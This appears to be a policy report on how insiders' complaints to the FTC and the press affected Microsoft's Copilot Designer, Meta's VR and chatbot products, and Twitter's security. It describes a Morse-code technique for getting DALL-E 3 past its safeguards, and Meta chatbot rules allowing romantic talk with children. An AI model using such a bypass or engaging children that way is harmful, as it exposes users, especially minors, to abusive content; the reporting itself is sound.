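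On 14 February he described these examples in a post to an internal channel for reaching senior leaders and argued that Microsoft should temporarily withdraw Copilot Designer. Jones also wrote that the tool was fairly good at catching blood and widespread gun violence, and that the product team's job was difficult because of the way OpenAI had trained the model. The post received more than 70,000 views. He also met the senior managers responsible for the product, and spoke that month to staff of the US Senate's commerce committee. Microsoft kept Copilot Designer available without the warnings he wanted.

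On 6 March, Jones wrote to Lina Khan, then FTC chair, and to the Microsoft board committee that oversees environmental, social and public policy. He also posted the Khan letter on LinkedIn, according to WHDH's *Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive images*.

Jones told Khan that Microsoft was marketing Copilot Designer as safe for everyone, including children of any age, while the company knew internally that it produced harmful images. He gave one specific prompt, "car accident", quoted OpenAI's system card, and listed other kinds of harmful content, including political bias, underage drinking and conspiracy theories. He wrote that Microsoft had declined to withdraw the tool and had then failed to take two much easier steps, adding warnings to the product and changing its Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

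He asked the FTC to help educate the public about the risks, especially parents and teachers who might recommend the tool for schoolwork, and to work with companies on safer AI and clearer disclosure. He did not allege a breach of Section 5 or ask for an investigation.

He asked much more of the board. He wanted independent inquiries into whether Microsoft's legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete his letter, into management's decision to keep marketing products with known and undisclosed risks, and into how the company handled reports about AI. He also sent the board a link to an archive of more than 200 worrying pictures from Copilot Designer. He did not mention the archive in the letter to Khan, although he offered to provide more details. Unless the agency took up that offer, it had only a single prompt and a passage from a public document to work with.

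### What Microsoft had changed by 8 March

CNBC interviewed Jones, tried the tool and published its story on the day he sent the letters. By Friday 8 March, CNBC found that Copilot Designer was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", which is slang for cannabis. The tool also refused to draw teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles. Users whose prompts were blocked saw a new message saying that the prompt might conflict with Microsoft's policy. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* quotes the message's warning that more violations "may lead to automatic suspension of your access".

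Other prompts still produced harmful pictures. According to Neowin's summary of CNBC's tests, "car accident" could still produce images of bodies with mutated faces. CNBC could also still make a picture of Elsa, from Disney's *Frozen*, in front of wrecked buildings. Neither Neowin nor The Decoder mentions whether the women in underwear still appeared or reports a new age rating or a general warning for parents.

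A Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC that the company was adding controls to "strengthen our safety filters and mitigate misuse of the system". That describes the response to the Swift pictures well but fits Jones's complaint badly, because a student who types "pro-life" while making a poster for a school debate isn't misusing the system. After the change, that student would get a warning about suspension instead of a picture.

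### Why a prompt filter does not repair a model

An image generator learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures which shapes, objects and people tend to go with which words, and it uses those associations to draw a picture from a prompt. If many of the women it saw near cars were posing in swimwear at car shows, for example, it may add such a woman to a crash scene. Jones told CNBC that his results showed him what the training data probably contained and how little anyone had cleaned it. OpenAI said it had worked to remove the most explicit sexual and violent material. Both may be right, because removing only the most explicit material could leave in a picture of a woman in lingerie on the hood of a car.

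The company that runs such a tool can check the words of the prompt before the model receives them, reword the prompt, check the finished picture before the user sees it, or change the model through further training. Blocking "pro choice" was a check on the prompt. It didn't change what the model had learned about abortion, so a user who typed "abortion rights march" might have seen the same demon.

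Jones later found an example of this weakness. People could write a prompt in Morse code and, through OpenAI's GPT-4, get DALL-E 3 to draw pictures that the system would have refused if they had asked in English, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The safeguards missed the request in Morse code, but the model could still draw the picture.

Blocking words also hinders people who have ordinary reasons to use them. Few customers would miss "four twenty", but a driving instructor or an insurance company might well want a picture of a car accident, which may be why Microsoft did not block that prompt.

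Checking the finished picture works better, since the user's wording no longer matters. Good filters of this kind can protect users from a great deal even if the model stays the same. ChatGPT also used DALL-E 3, and Jones told O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that ChatGPT's safeguards already handled "many of the issues with Copilot Designer". On his account, Microsoft could have made its product considerably safer without waiting for OpenAI to retrain anything. However, the model still produces harmful pictures, and the filter has to catch every one.

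In his December letter, Jones asked OpenAI to start by removing harmful content from the training data, and wrote that it was "not sufficient to add content filtering to a dangerous model" after training. Microsoft could hardly have had a DALL-E 3 retrained that way ready in the two days after CNBC's story, even if OpenAI had been willing to make one.

Retraining on cleaner data may not be enough by itself either. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company developed its own image model, MAI-Image-1, launched in autumn 2025. The team first filtered material such as explicit violence and child sexual abuse out of the training data. Next, it tested the model with all external filters off and found that hostile prompts could still produce some harmful pictures. It then added filters for prompts and finished pictures, tested again, and made the child-safety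 filter stricter, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures.

Testing a model with its filters off can show whether a company has repaired the model or only hidden the fault. CNBC could not run this test because outsiders had access only to the finished product. Still, the prompt "car accident" continued to produce mutated faces, which strongly suggests that Microsoft had not changed the model by 8 March.

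### What led to the changes

Jones reported problems inside Microsoft for three months and saw no improvement in the faults he described. Microsoft strengthened Designer within days of 404 Media's story about the Swift pictures, and it blocked several prompts within two days of Jones's March letters and CNBC's story. Judging by timing alone, the letter to the FTC and the news coverage are equally likely to have prompted the March changes.

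Microsoft's choice of prompts suggests that it worked from CNBC's reporting, or perhaps from the archive Jones had sent the board, rather than from the FTC's copy of the complaint. "Car accident", the only prompt Jones quoted to the FTC, was still producing disturbing pictures on 8 March. The rifle prompt and "pro choice" were in his February post, which he attached to the letter to the board, and both appeared in the press coverage. "Four twenty" is in none of his letters.

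The rifle prompt also allows a comparison between internal escalation and publicity for the same defect. On 14 February, Jones gave Microsoft's staff the exact wording and said he had reported the problem before and it was still not fixed. The prompt still worked three weeks later, but Microsoft blocked it within two days of national coverage. Blocking it was evidently easy, so the delay must have come from how the company routed reports internally or from the low priority someone gave this one.

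The blocked prompts matched the publicity so closely that the timing was probably not a coincidence, though the product team may have been preparing the blocks since February. Microsoft was also under other pressure. In late February, Google had suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after it drew people of colour as German soldiers of 1943, and Jones cited this to Microsoft's board as the example to follow.

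Publicity did not always work. Avram Piltch, an editor at Tom's Hardware, published a story in early January about offensive pictures from Copilot Designer and similar tools. He reported in *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* that on the day of Jones's letter he could still produce an "Elsa-branded pistol", and that the words "Jewish boss" produced antisemitic caricatures. GeekWire's coverage of the January letter had drawn statements from Microsoft and OpenAI, but it concerned a technique that readers could not try.

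The March story combined prompts that anyone could type with an employee who could show that his company had known about the results. The complaint to the FTC probably helped by making this national news. The agency itself is less likely to have had any effect by 8 March. It confirmed on 6 March that it had received the letter and declined to comment further, and two days is very little time for staff to read a complaint, decide that it matters and contact a company. Microsoft's lawyers may still have taken the letter seriously because it put in writing that the company knew about the defect, but there is no public evidence of what they thought.

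### Whether the stronger claim was unfairness or deception

Jones wrote as an engineer and did not organize his facts around the legal tests for unfair and deceptive practices. An FTC lawyer could have read his letter as a complaint about either or both.

The unfairness claim is weakest on substantial injury. Jones had argued in his internal post that realistic pictures of children with rifles would add to the trauma of school shootings, and quoted OpenAI's statement that exposure to sexually objectifying images harms the wellbeing of women and girls. But he did not identify anyone hurt by Copilot Designer's pictures, and distress alone does not ordinarily count as substantial injury.

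His case was stronger on the other parts of the test. People cannot avoid a sexualised picture that they had no reason to expect from the words "car accident", although they can stop using the tool after the first one. The safeguards were also a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, since ChatGPT apparently had many of them already. The FTC could have charged Microsoft with leaving them out, an approach similar to the one it took in the Rite Aid case.

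The Swift pictures caused a more serious injury to a real person. But users made them on purpose, so a case about them would have faced the objection about customer misuse that later undid the Rytr order.

Deception was the better claim, partly because the FTC would not have had to prove that the pictures injured anyone. Microsoft had run a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." The slogan alone is weak evidence, because Microsoft could reply that it described how easy the product was to get. The "E for Everyone" rating is much more specific. A parent would reasonably take it to mean that a child who asks for a picture of a car accident will not get one of a woman in her underwear, and most parents would care about that when deciding whether to allow the app. OpenAI had disclosed the risk in its system card, but very few parents read such technical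 reports.

The main gap in Jones's evidence was how often the tool produced harmful pictures. He had collected more than 200, but he did not say in his letters how many pictures he had generated to find them. If "car accident" produced a sexualised picture once in ten attempts, the rating was plainly misleading, but at once in 50,000 Microsoft could argue that no product of this kind is perfect. Jones was not on the product team and may not have had access to its test results, but the FTC could have demanded them.

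A deception charge was the stronger claim, but it would probably have led to a weaker remedy, because Microsoft could have answered it with a new rating and a warning. Jones had proposed both as a fallback when the company would not withdraw the product. They would have helped parents and cost little, but by his account he could not get Microsoft to adopt them.

### After the letter

OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment in March, according to The Star's *Microsoft staffer warns regulators about harmful AI content* (2024). Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's work in testing its technology and again recommended its internal reporting channels. Two months later, Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI and used Designer as an example of how its safety programmes shape its products, according to Neowin's *Microsoft releases its first annual AI transparency report*.

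The FTC has announced no action in response to the letter. AIWI found no public information on whether the agency or Microsoft's board had taken up any of Jones's requests. The FTC could have opened and closed an inquiry without announcing it, but it is fairly safe to conclude that the letter led to no order, fine or public settlement. Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer.

Jones kept his job, according to AIWI, and went on testing AI products in his spare time. The group's account mentions no demotion, so the demand to delete his LinkedIn post is the clearest known attempt to restrain him. OpenAI met him to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for finding the Morse code problem.

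Microsoft's reporting system has grown considerably since Jones criticised it. In its 2026 report, the company wrote that it had updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI and had adopted standard procedures for 13 kinds of AI incident. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, which led to more than 600 full AI safety or security cases. The centre classed 13 percent of its cases as harm from the AI itself, a category that the person who closed Jones's report in 2023 apparently did not have. Any link to his letters is a guess, because Microsoft does not mention him and had many other reasons to expand the system. The figures don't count employees' submissions separately or measure how quickly the product teams fixed the problems described.

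More recent evidence about Copilot's pictures comes from *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), which drew on leaked internal documents from contractors whom Microsoft uses to improve Copilot's image editing. Users' requests included shortening a real woman's skirt and enlarging her breasts. The contractors were hired to judge which of two edited pictures better fulfilled a request, not to flag harmful requests. If Microsoft trains the tool on their judgments, as companies commonly do with such ratings, it may become better at the edits they objected to. One contractor asked on an internal message board who had decided that "basically generating porn is what Copilot is now focused on", and at least one person who worked on the prompts spoke to 404 Media.

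## Meta: FTC complaints about virtual reality and a press leak about chatbots

Shane Jones's letter to the FTC and CNBC's story about Copilot Designer appeared on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate. Insiders at Meta used different routes for different problems. In 2025, several of them took concerns about children in virtual reality (VR) to the FTC. The same year, Reuters obtained internal Meta rules that allowed the company's AI chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

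The VR complaints are about a platform, not a safety defect in an AI model. The dangers they describe come from other users and from the data Meta's headsets collect. The complaints are a useful comparison with the chatbot case because the company, regulator and year were the same, and both problems involved children.

### Counting children by their voices

Horizon Worlds is Meta's main social platform for VR. People wearing a headset enter as cartoonish avatars, play games and talk aloud to strangers. The headset can record their voices, movements and surroundings. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a company that knows it is collecting personal information from a child under 13 must first tell the parents and get their consent. Meta did not allow children under 13 in Horizon Worlds until November 2024, when it began to admit 10- to 12-year-olds who had a child account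 and a parent's approval.

Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, told the FTC in April 2025 that many children were using standard accounts, which Meta intends for people aged 13 and over. Fairplay's lawyers, Hinkle and Bouffard (2025), reported in *Request for Investigation of Meta Platforms, Inc* that at least 33 percent of the users the group's researchers met were under 13.

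To reach that figure, the researchers made a new account with no friends or contacts, registered to an adult, and visited 12 of the worlds that Meta listed among the day's 20 most popular. They made 26 visits of at least ten minutes each, never spoke, and recorded everything. Two people then reviewed the recordings separately, comparing the voices with reference recordings of children under 13. They counted a user as a child only if both flagged the voice and they could match it to a particular avatar. They counted 170 children among 510 users.

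Fairplay could also work out which kind of account the children had. Before the November change, a child account could not enter at all. Afterward, someone with a child account could talk only to contacts a parent had approved, and no parent had approved Fairplay's researcher, so any child the researcher could hear had to be using a standard account. Fairplay checked this by sending one account of each kind into the same world, and neither user could hear the other.

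The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Many users kept their microphones off, and the researchers could not count silent children, so the true share may be higher. But a 13-year-old can easily sound like a 12-year-old, and reference recordings of younger children cannot be used to measure how often listeners make that mistake. The visits also included after-school hours and the most popular worlds, which may attract more children than the platform as a whole. The researchers counted 55 percent of users as children in Spin the Bottle, a shooting game, and found none in Gatsby's Bar 18+. But even if a third of the flagged voices belonged to teenagers, more than 110 children would remain, over a fifth of everyone the researchers met.

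Hinkle and Bouffard suggested that the problem might be getting worse, because 44 percent of the users in the April 2025 visits sounded under 13. This is weak evidence, since there were apparently only five of those visits and they covered a different mix of worlds.

Under COPPA, Fairplay also had to show that Meta knew it had child users. Meta pays "community guides" to greet people in the platform's central square, and Fairplay recorded one advising an adult to look for 18+ worlds "because you know, there are children on this platform". Of 626 customer reviews that Meta published in its store over about five months, 112 mentioned children. The FTC relied on similar evidence in 2019, when it argued that Musical.ly, the forerunner of TikTok, knew it had child users because their youth was obvious from their profile pictures. Unlike Section 5, COPPA also lets the FTC seek fines for a first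 violation.

### Kelly Stonelake's statement

Fairplay had gathered all of this from outside Meta and had finished its investigation when it approached Kelly Stonelake. She had spent nearly 15 years at Meta and led marketing for Horizon Worlds from July 2022 until she went on medical leave in early 2023. Meta laid her off in January 2024. Fairplay attached her sworn statement to its filing, which added an insider's account to the complaint.

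Stonelake swore that executives knew from their own experience that children were in Horizon Worlds. From the end of October 2022 they met there to test the product, and struggled to talk over "very young, high pitched children's voices". By her account, they responded by holding later tests in closed worlds. She named six executives who had told her on separate occasions not to write down conversations or decisions about children because of "legal risks". When a marketing director objected that Meta could not honestly advertise the product in its current state, a senior product manager asked Stonelake how fast she could "shut her up". Stonelake refused, and her managers stopped including her in leadership meetings.

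Stonelake's complaint could be very useful to an investigator. She told the FTC which messages, meeting notes and launch assessments to demand, and gave the reference number of an internal post about research on teenagers. She also explained why some of the records might not exist. If managers told people not to write things down, the FTC would have to question those who were present at the discussions.

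However, apart from some documents she saw as she was leaving, she had no first-hand knowledge of events inside Meta after early 2023, so she could say little about what the company knew in 2025. She had also left on bad terms and refused a severance agreement that would have required her to hold Meta harmless. At least one of her dates is wrong. She placed the FTC's lawsuit against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, in October 2022, but the agency filed it on 19 December. The mistake matters a little because she described her team circulating the news while arguing over whether to let teenagers in by mid-December.

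She also described a case in which raising a concern internally may have worked. Meta had planned to open Horizon Worlds to teenagers on its headsets in September 2022, nearly two weeks before the parental controls would be ready. Stonelake objected at a product review in August, and a senior manager dismissed her concern. Within days, Meta announced that manager's departure, and the head of its metaverse business postponed the launch until the controls were ready. Stonelake thought he was protecting the company rather than its users, but the delay spared teenagers nearly two weeks on the platform without parental controls. Meta did not admit them until April 2023.

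### Six insiders and the missing research

A second complaint reached the FTC five months after Fairplay's. On 8 September 2025 Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents insiders who report wrongdoing, announced that six of its clients had sent a detailed disclosure about Meta to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the FTC. The SEC polices what companies tell investors, and the six alleged that Meta's leaders had lied about child safety to shareholders, Congress and the public.

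They mainly alleged that Meta had deleted or altered its own safety research, including research on sexual harassment and grooming of children in VR. According to Whistleblower Aid, managers told researchers to stop asking questions about harm, and one researcher who admitted feeling uneasy about this got the reply "swallow that ick". The six described a teenager whose sibling, under ten, regularly received sexual advances from strangers in VR. They also alleged that an approved project to improve age checks ended abruptly once it reached the company's top leadership. Meanwhile, Meta was working to lower its minimum age for VR from 13 to 10.

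If Meta told parents that its VR products were safer than its own research suggested, the FTC could charge it with deception. But if the six are right, some of the best evidence of how often children were harmed no longer exists, and the agency would have to rely on what the researchers remember or kept.

Meta denied the allegations. A spokesperson said at the time that the six had stitched a few examples together into a false story, and that the company had approved almost 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its VR division since the start of 2022. The number of studies does not show what happened to their findings, which was the subject of the allegations. Meta was still making a similar general defence in August 2026, insisting that it had a long history of protecting its youngest customers, according to Associated Press' *Meta defends its child safety efforts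 but critics say the social media* (2026).

Outsiders cannot easily tell how either complaint affected Horizon Worlds. A reporter could retype a Copilot Designer prompt to see whether Microsoft had blocked it, but checking Horizon Worlds would mean repeating Fairplay's months of visits, preferably to the same worlds at the same hours. Meta's decision to admit child accounts cannot have been a response, because it came more than four months before Fairplay complained.

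Any effect on the FTC would be no easier to trace. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, and it was already pursuing Meta over privacy. In 2023 it proposed changing an earlier order to ban the company from profiting from minors' data, and in January 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 that they had the authority to modify the order. Fairplay asked the FTC to consider its evidence in those proceedings. The VR complaints came two years after that case began, so even if the ban takes effect, it would not show that they influenced the agency.

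### How Meta's safety staff lost the argument over chatbots

The chatbot story also began with employees objecting internally. Their objections became public two years later, through a lawsuit. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was suing Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. His office obtained staff emails and messages through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They became public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them in detail.

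Meta released its AI companions, chatbots with personalities that users could befriend or flirt with, in early 2024. That January, Ravi Sinha, the company's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to sell a product that created under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried about teenage users because sexual conversation might become the companions' main use. He asked in an email whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for".

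The safety staff seem to have persuaded Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, on at least one point. According to a February message, he thought that adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance, and that companions should not have explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. But he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship", according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February.

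The staff then lost an argument over parental controls. In March an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the AI group had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. In the same exchange, employees mentioned work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

The documents that New Mexico cited include nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself. Other people describe his views in them, and some had a reason to invoke his authority. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed out that even these documents showed him saying that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. That is a fair reading of the February message, but the position it described still allowed romantic conversations with a 15-year-old, and parents had no way to turn the chatbots off.

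### Reuters publishes the rules

In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role play with users of all ages, and that some of the chatbots played underage characters. Four months later Reuters obtained the rules behind this behaviour. According to the Reuters story published by Dawn, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots.

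The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but permitted a chatbot to admire the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta deleted the passages permitting flirting and romantic role play with children less than two weeks after Reuters sent it questions in early August, and before the story appeared on the 14th. Meta may have made other changes after the *Journal*'s story in April, but it left that written permission in place until a reporter had the text and was about to publish it.

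Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. They seem more likely to have been deliberate than accidental, because several departments had approved the document and employees had been working on romantic chatbots for under-18s the year before. Still, a few bad examples could get into a document of that length by mistake.

The deletion's effect on the chatbots is less clear. People who rate a chatbot's replies during training use rules like Meta's to decide which ones to approve, so changing the rules affects future training but not what the model has already learned. Stone admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. He also said that the company had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. Meta declined to release the new version, so outsiders had to take its word that the rules had changed,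 and that assurance did not show whether the chatbots behaved differently.

### Seven companies receive questions from the FTC

Politicians responded quickly. On 15 August, the Republican senator Hawley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg, demanding that Meta preserve its records and produce documents for Congress (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Ed Markey, a Democratic senator who had already written to Meta about chatbots in September 2023, complained that the company had not changed the rules until Reuters made them public.

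On 11 September, four weeks after Reuters published the rules, the FTC (2025) announced 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Such orders compel companies to supply information for a study. The commissioners voted 3–0 to ask how these companies test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children.

The leak was one of several reasons for the study. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) cites the rules but opens with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. His case had reached a California court in late August. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) refers to reports that companies "might have been warned by their own employees" and cites newspaper articles from April and May. Holyoak had been encouraging the FTC in speeches since April to carry out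 such a study, so the idea predated the Reuters story. Neither commissioner mentioned a complaint from an insider, and employees' warnings had reached them through the newspapers.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asked about issues that had been disputed inside Meta. It gave each company 45 days to answer and requested documents on how the company had decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations with minors. It also asked which safeguards the company had considered before release, and why it had rejected any of them. A full answer from Meta would have to cover the parental controls that its staff had pushed for in March 2024.

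The public may never see that answer, because the FTC publishes confidential business information from such studies only in aggregate or anonymous form. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that it had chosen few companies so that the report would not be outdated when it came out. The report had still not been published in late June 2026, more than nine months after the orders. According to Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, the agency by then also expected the findings to inform its enforcement strategy on chatbots, so the companies' answers may eventually lead to cases.

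### Limits on teenagers' access

Meta added restrictions to its chatbots for teenagers in stages. On 17 October 2025, the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer announced that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics their children discussed (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). Meta was already limiting teenagers to characters focused on subjects such as education and sport. The new controls were close to what staff had asked for 19 months earlier, except that they did not let parents turn off Meta's general AI assistant.

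Meta had also begun to describe its chatbots' replies to teenagers as inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and up. In April 2026, after reaching an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, it added a note that the association neither rates nor endorses Meta's content. The note corrected an impression parents might have had of the chatbots but did not change how the chatbots behaved.

On 23 January 2026 the company went much further, saying that within weeks it would stop teenagers everywhere from using its existing AI characters until a new version was ready. Blocking access protects teenagers from the characters even if the model is unchanged.

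The pause is temporary, though, and teenagers kept access to the AI assistant. It also depends on Meta identifying teenagers, either from the birthday on the account or with software that estimates age. Fairplay's researchers had met well over a hundred apparent children on a platform where Meta was supposed to keep them off standard accounts. Stonelake had warned the FTC not to rely on Meta's assurances that it could detect underage users with AI, because the company had been making similar claims since 2022.

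Meta said the pause was to let it concentrate on the new version. The timing suggests that New Mexico's lawsuit mattered too. The staff messages became public three days later, and the trial was due to begin in February. Meta must have known what was in the documents. It had also spent five months answering to senators and the FTC, so the decision can't be attributed to any one of these pressures.

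Later, in October 2026, Meta began extending parental supervision tools to its Meta AI assistant app worldwide, so that parents could monitor and restrict their teenagers' activity in the app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

### Why the leak seemed to work better

The leak got the worst passages removed from Meta's rules in less than two weeks and helped to start a federal study within a month. It brought results faster than the FTC complaints did, but the virtual reality and chatbot problems differed in ways that could explain much of that gap. Speed alone therefore doesn't show that an insider who wants a product fixed should call a reporter instead of going to the FTC.

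A company loses nothing by deleting a few paragraphs. Keeping children out of VR is harder, because they can lie about their age or borrow a headset that a parent has already logged into. Strict age checks would also annoy adults and turn away some of the teenagers whom, by Stonelake's account, Meta most wanted to attract. If someone had leaked the VR research to Reuters instead, Meta could not have fixed the problem in two weeks even if it had wanted to.

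The evidence also differed greatly. Anyone could understand the chatbot rules in a few seconds, and Meta had confirmed that they were genuine. On VR, the FTC had a former manager's memories from more than two years earlier, an estimate based on the sound of people's voices, and a disclosure alleging that the company had destroyed some of the evidence. A regulator with subpoena power might be able to build a case from that, but it would need time, while a newspaper can print a damning sentence the same week.

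Chatbots also had more political momentum, though the VR complaints got publicity too. Jason Sattizahn, one of the six insiders, and Cayce Savage, who had led research on young VR users, testified before a Senate subcommittee the day after the disclosure. But Horizon Worlds was one company's product, while AI companions were a new industry with several large firms and a teenager's death in the news. By June 2026, at least seven states had passed laws on how chatbots may treat minors, according to MLex.

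Meta faced a lot of other legal pressure throughout, including a former employee's lawsuit over WhatsApp's security. The pressure from the states was probably the most expensive. In August 2026 Meta settled with attorneys general across the country, and separately with Texas, over harm to minors. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the possible cost at about $18 billion. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off and default blocks on its apps at night. By suing, state officials could demand documents and product changes, which neither a reporter nor a complainant could do.

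The limited early changes are another reason not to give the leak too much credit. Within two weeks, Meta had only edited a document. It took another five months to remove teenagers' access to the characters, and by then a state had the internal emails and a trial date.

A fairer test would be a case in which an employee sent the chatbot rules only to the FTC. Unlike Reuters, the agency could have demanded the drafts and emails behind the rules. But it would have done so in confidence, and Meta would not have faced the pressure of a publication date.

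## Twitter and WhatsApp: complaints about companies already under an FTC order

Meta was already under an FTC order when insiders complained about its virtual reality products, and so was Twitter when its former head of security, Peiter Zatko, complained to the government in 2022. Zatko accused Twitter of breaking its order. Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at Meta's messaging app WhatsApp, made the same accusation against Meta in a 2025 lawsuit. Both cases concern data security rather than AI models, but the FTC can put an AI company under the same kind of order.

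### What an order adds

An insider at a company with no order has to persuade the FTC that a practice is unfair or deceptive. To make an unfairness case, Shane Jones would have had to show that Copilot Designer's pictures caused substantial injury. If a company is under a consent order, the insider only has to show that it failed to do something the order requires. If the order required yearly security tests and the company skipped one, nobody needs to weigh the injury against the product's benefits.

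The FTC will also have a file on the company, because orders usually require compliance reports and security orders generally add regular assessments by an outside firm. Staff can compare an insider's account with what the company has told them. Violating an order can also lead to a fine, which a first violation of Section 5 generally can't.

How much an existing order helps an insider depends on its wording. Many orders require a "comprehensive" or "reasonable" programme, which makes it easier for the company to argue that it complied. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it demanded reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. A clause that limits access to employees with a documented need for the data is much more useful to an insider, because a list of who has access may be enough to prove a breach.

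### Zatko's complaint about Twitter

Zatko, a famous hacker also known as Mudge, joined Twitter in late 2020 after a major hack of its systems. Twitter fired him in January 2022, citing poor performance. That July he filed complaints with the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department, according to the Associated Press.

The order came from a settlement that Twitter agreed to in 2010 and the FTC finalised in March 2011. Hackers had gained control of Twitter's system at least twice, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. The requirements most relevant to Zatko's complaint were that Twitter stop misleading users about its security and run a comprehensive programme to protect their data.

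Zatko alleged that Twitter had broken both. Good Morning America reported his allegations that the company had falsely claimed to have a strong security plan and had misled users and the FTC for more than a decade. That September, he told a Senate committee that Twitter's security was more than ten years behind the industry standard. CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025) quotes his explanation that Twitter could not protect its data because "they don't know what data they have, where it lives". He added that employees needed too much access to too many systems.

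The FTC's original case also focused on excessive access, alleging that Twitter had given almost all its employees administrative control of the system. If Zatko was right, much the same fault had survived a decade under the order, despite the outside assessments that Twitter had to commission every two years. McNamara's *Twitter Whistleblower Exposes FTC's Ineffective Efforts to Protect User Data* treats Zatko's complaint as a sign that the agency may be unable to monitor its consent orders effectively. That worry is reasonable and a good argument for listening to insiders, but it rests on allegations that Twitter denied.

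Twitter called Zatko's account a false narrative "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies" and described its timing as opportunistic, according to ASIS International (2022), an association of security professionals. At the time, Twitter was suing Elon Musk to make him complete his purchase of the company, and Musk soon added Zatko's allegations to his reasons for backing out.

Zatko's main accusation concerned an FTC order, but he also had a practical reason to complain to the SEC. People who report to the SEC gain federal protection, and it can pay an informant up to 30 percent of the penalties in a successful case if the penalties exceed $1 million. According to KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*, one of his lawyers said he was motivated partly by the protection but not by the money.

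### The $150 million penalty came first

Twitter paid a $150 million penalty for violating the 2011 order, but it had agreed to pay in May 2022, about two months before Zatko complained. The case concerned a different practice. Users had given Twitter phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and Twitter had also used them to target advertising.

The penalty does show what a breach can cost. The Justice Department brought the case after a referral from the FTC, and its *Complaint* (2022) accused Twitter of violating Section 5 and the earlier order. The settlement also put Twitter under a new, more detailed order. Zatko's complaint therefore reached an agency that had just penalized Twitter and had new terms to enforce.

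### What the FTC did next

The complaint became public on 23 August 2022. The *Washington Post* had obtained a redacted copy of the 84-page filing from a senior Democratic aide in Congress, and two people familiar with the matter told the paper that the FTC was reviewing the allegations, according to the Press Herald's version of the story. In a letter that day, Senator Blumenthal's office (2022) urged the agency to investigate and seek civil penalties for any breach of the order.

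Two months later Musk bought Twitter after all and laid off about half its staff. In November the heads of security, privacy and compliance resigned, and the FTC, unusually, said publicly that it was following events there "with deep concern". Republican staff on a House committee reported in March 2023 that the agency had sent Twitter more than 350 demands for information since the takeover, and they considered the demands harassment. Twitter asked a federal court that summer to end or loosen the order, and a judge refused in November.

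The FTC did a great deal, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to Zatko. Investigators may well have used his complaint to decide what to ask for. But mass layoffs and the loss of three senior compliance figures would have worried the agency anyway, and they fit the timing of its demands better. Outsiders also cannot show that the FTC's reading of his complaint led Twitter to fix any of the weaknesses he listed.

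There is better evidence that the order itself protected users. In December 2022 Musk told staff to give outside writers extensive access to Twitter's internal records. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, later told Congress that long-serving security employees feared this would expose private information and might violate the order. They intervened, so the writers had to ask employees to look things up for them. Nobody had to complain to a regulator first. The employees could point their managers to a written duty and presumably warn them of a fine.

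### Baig's warnings at WhatsApp

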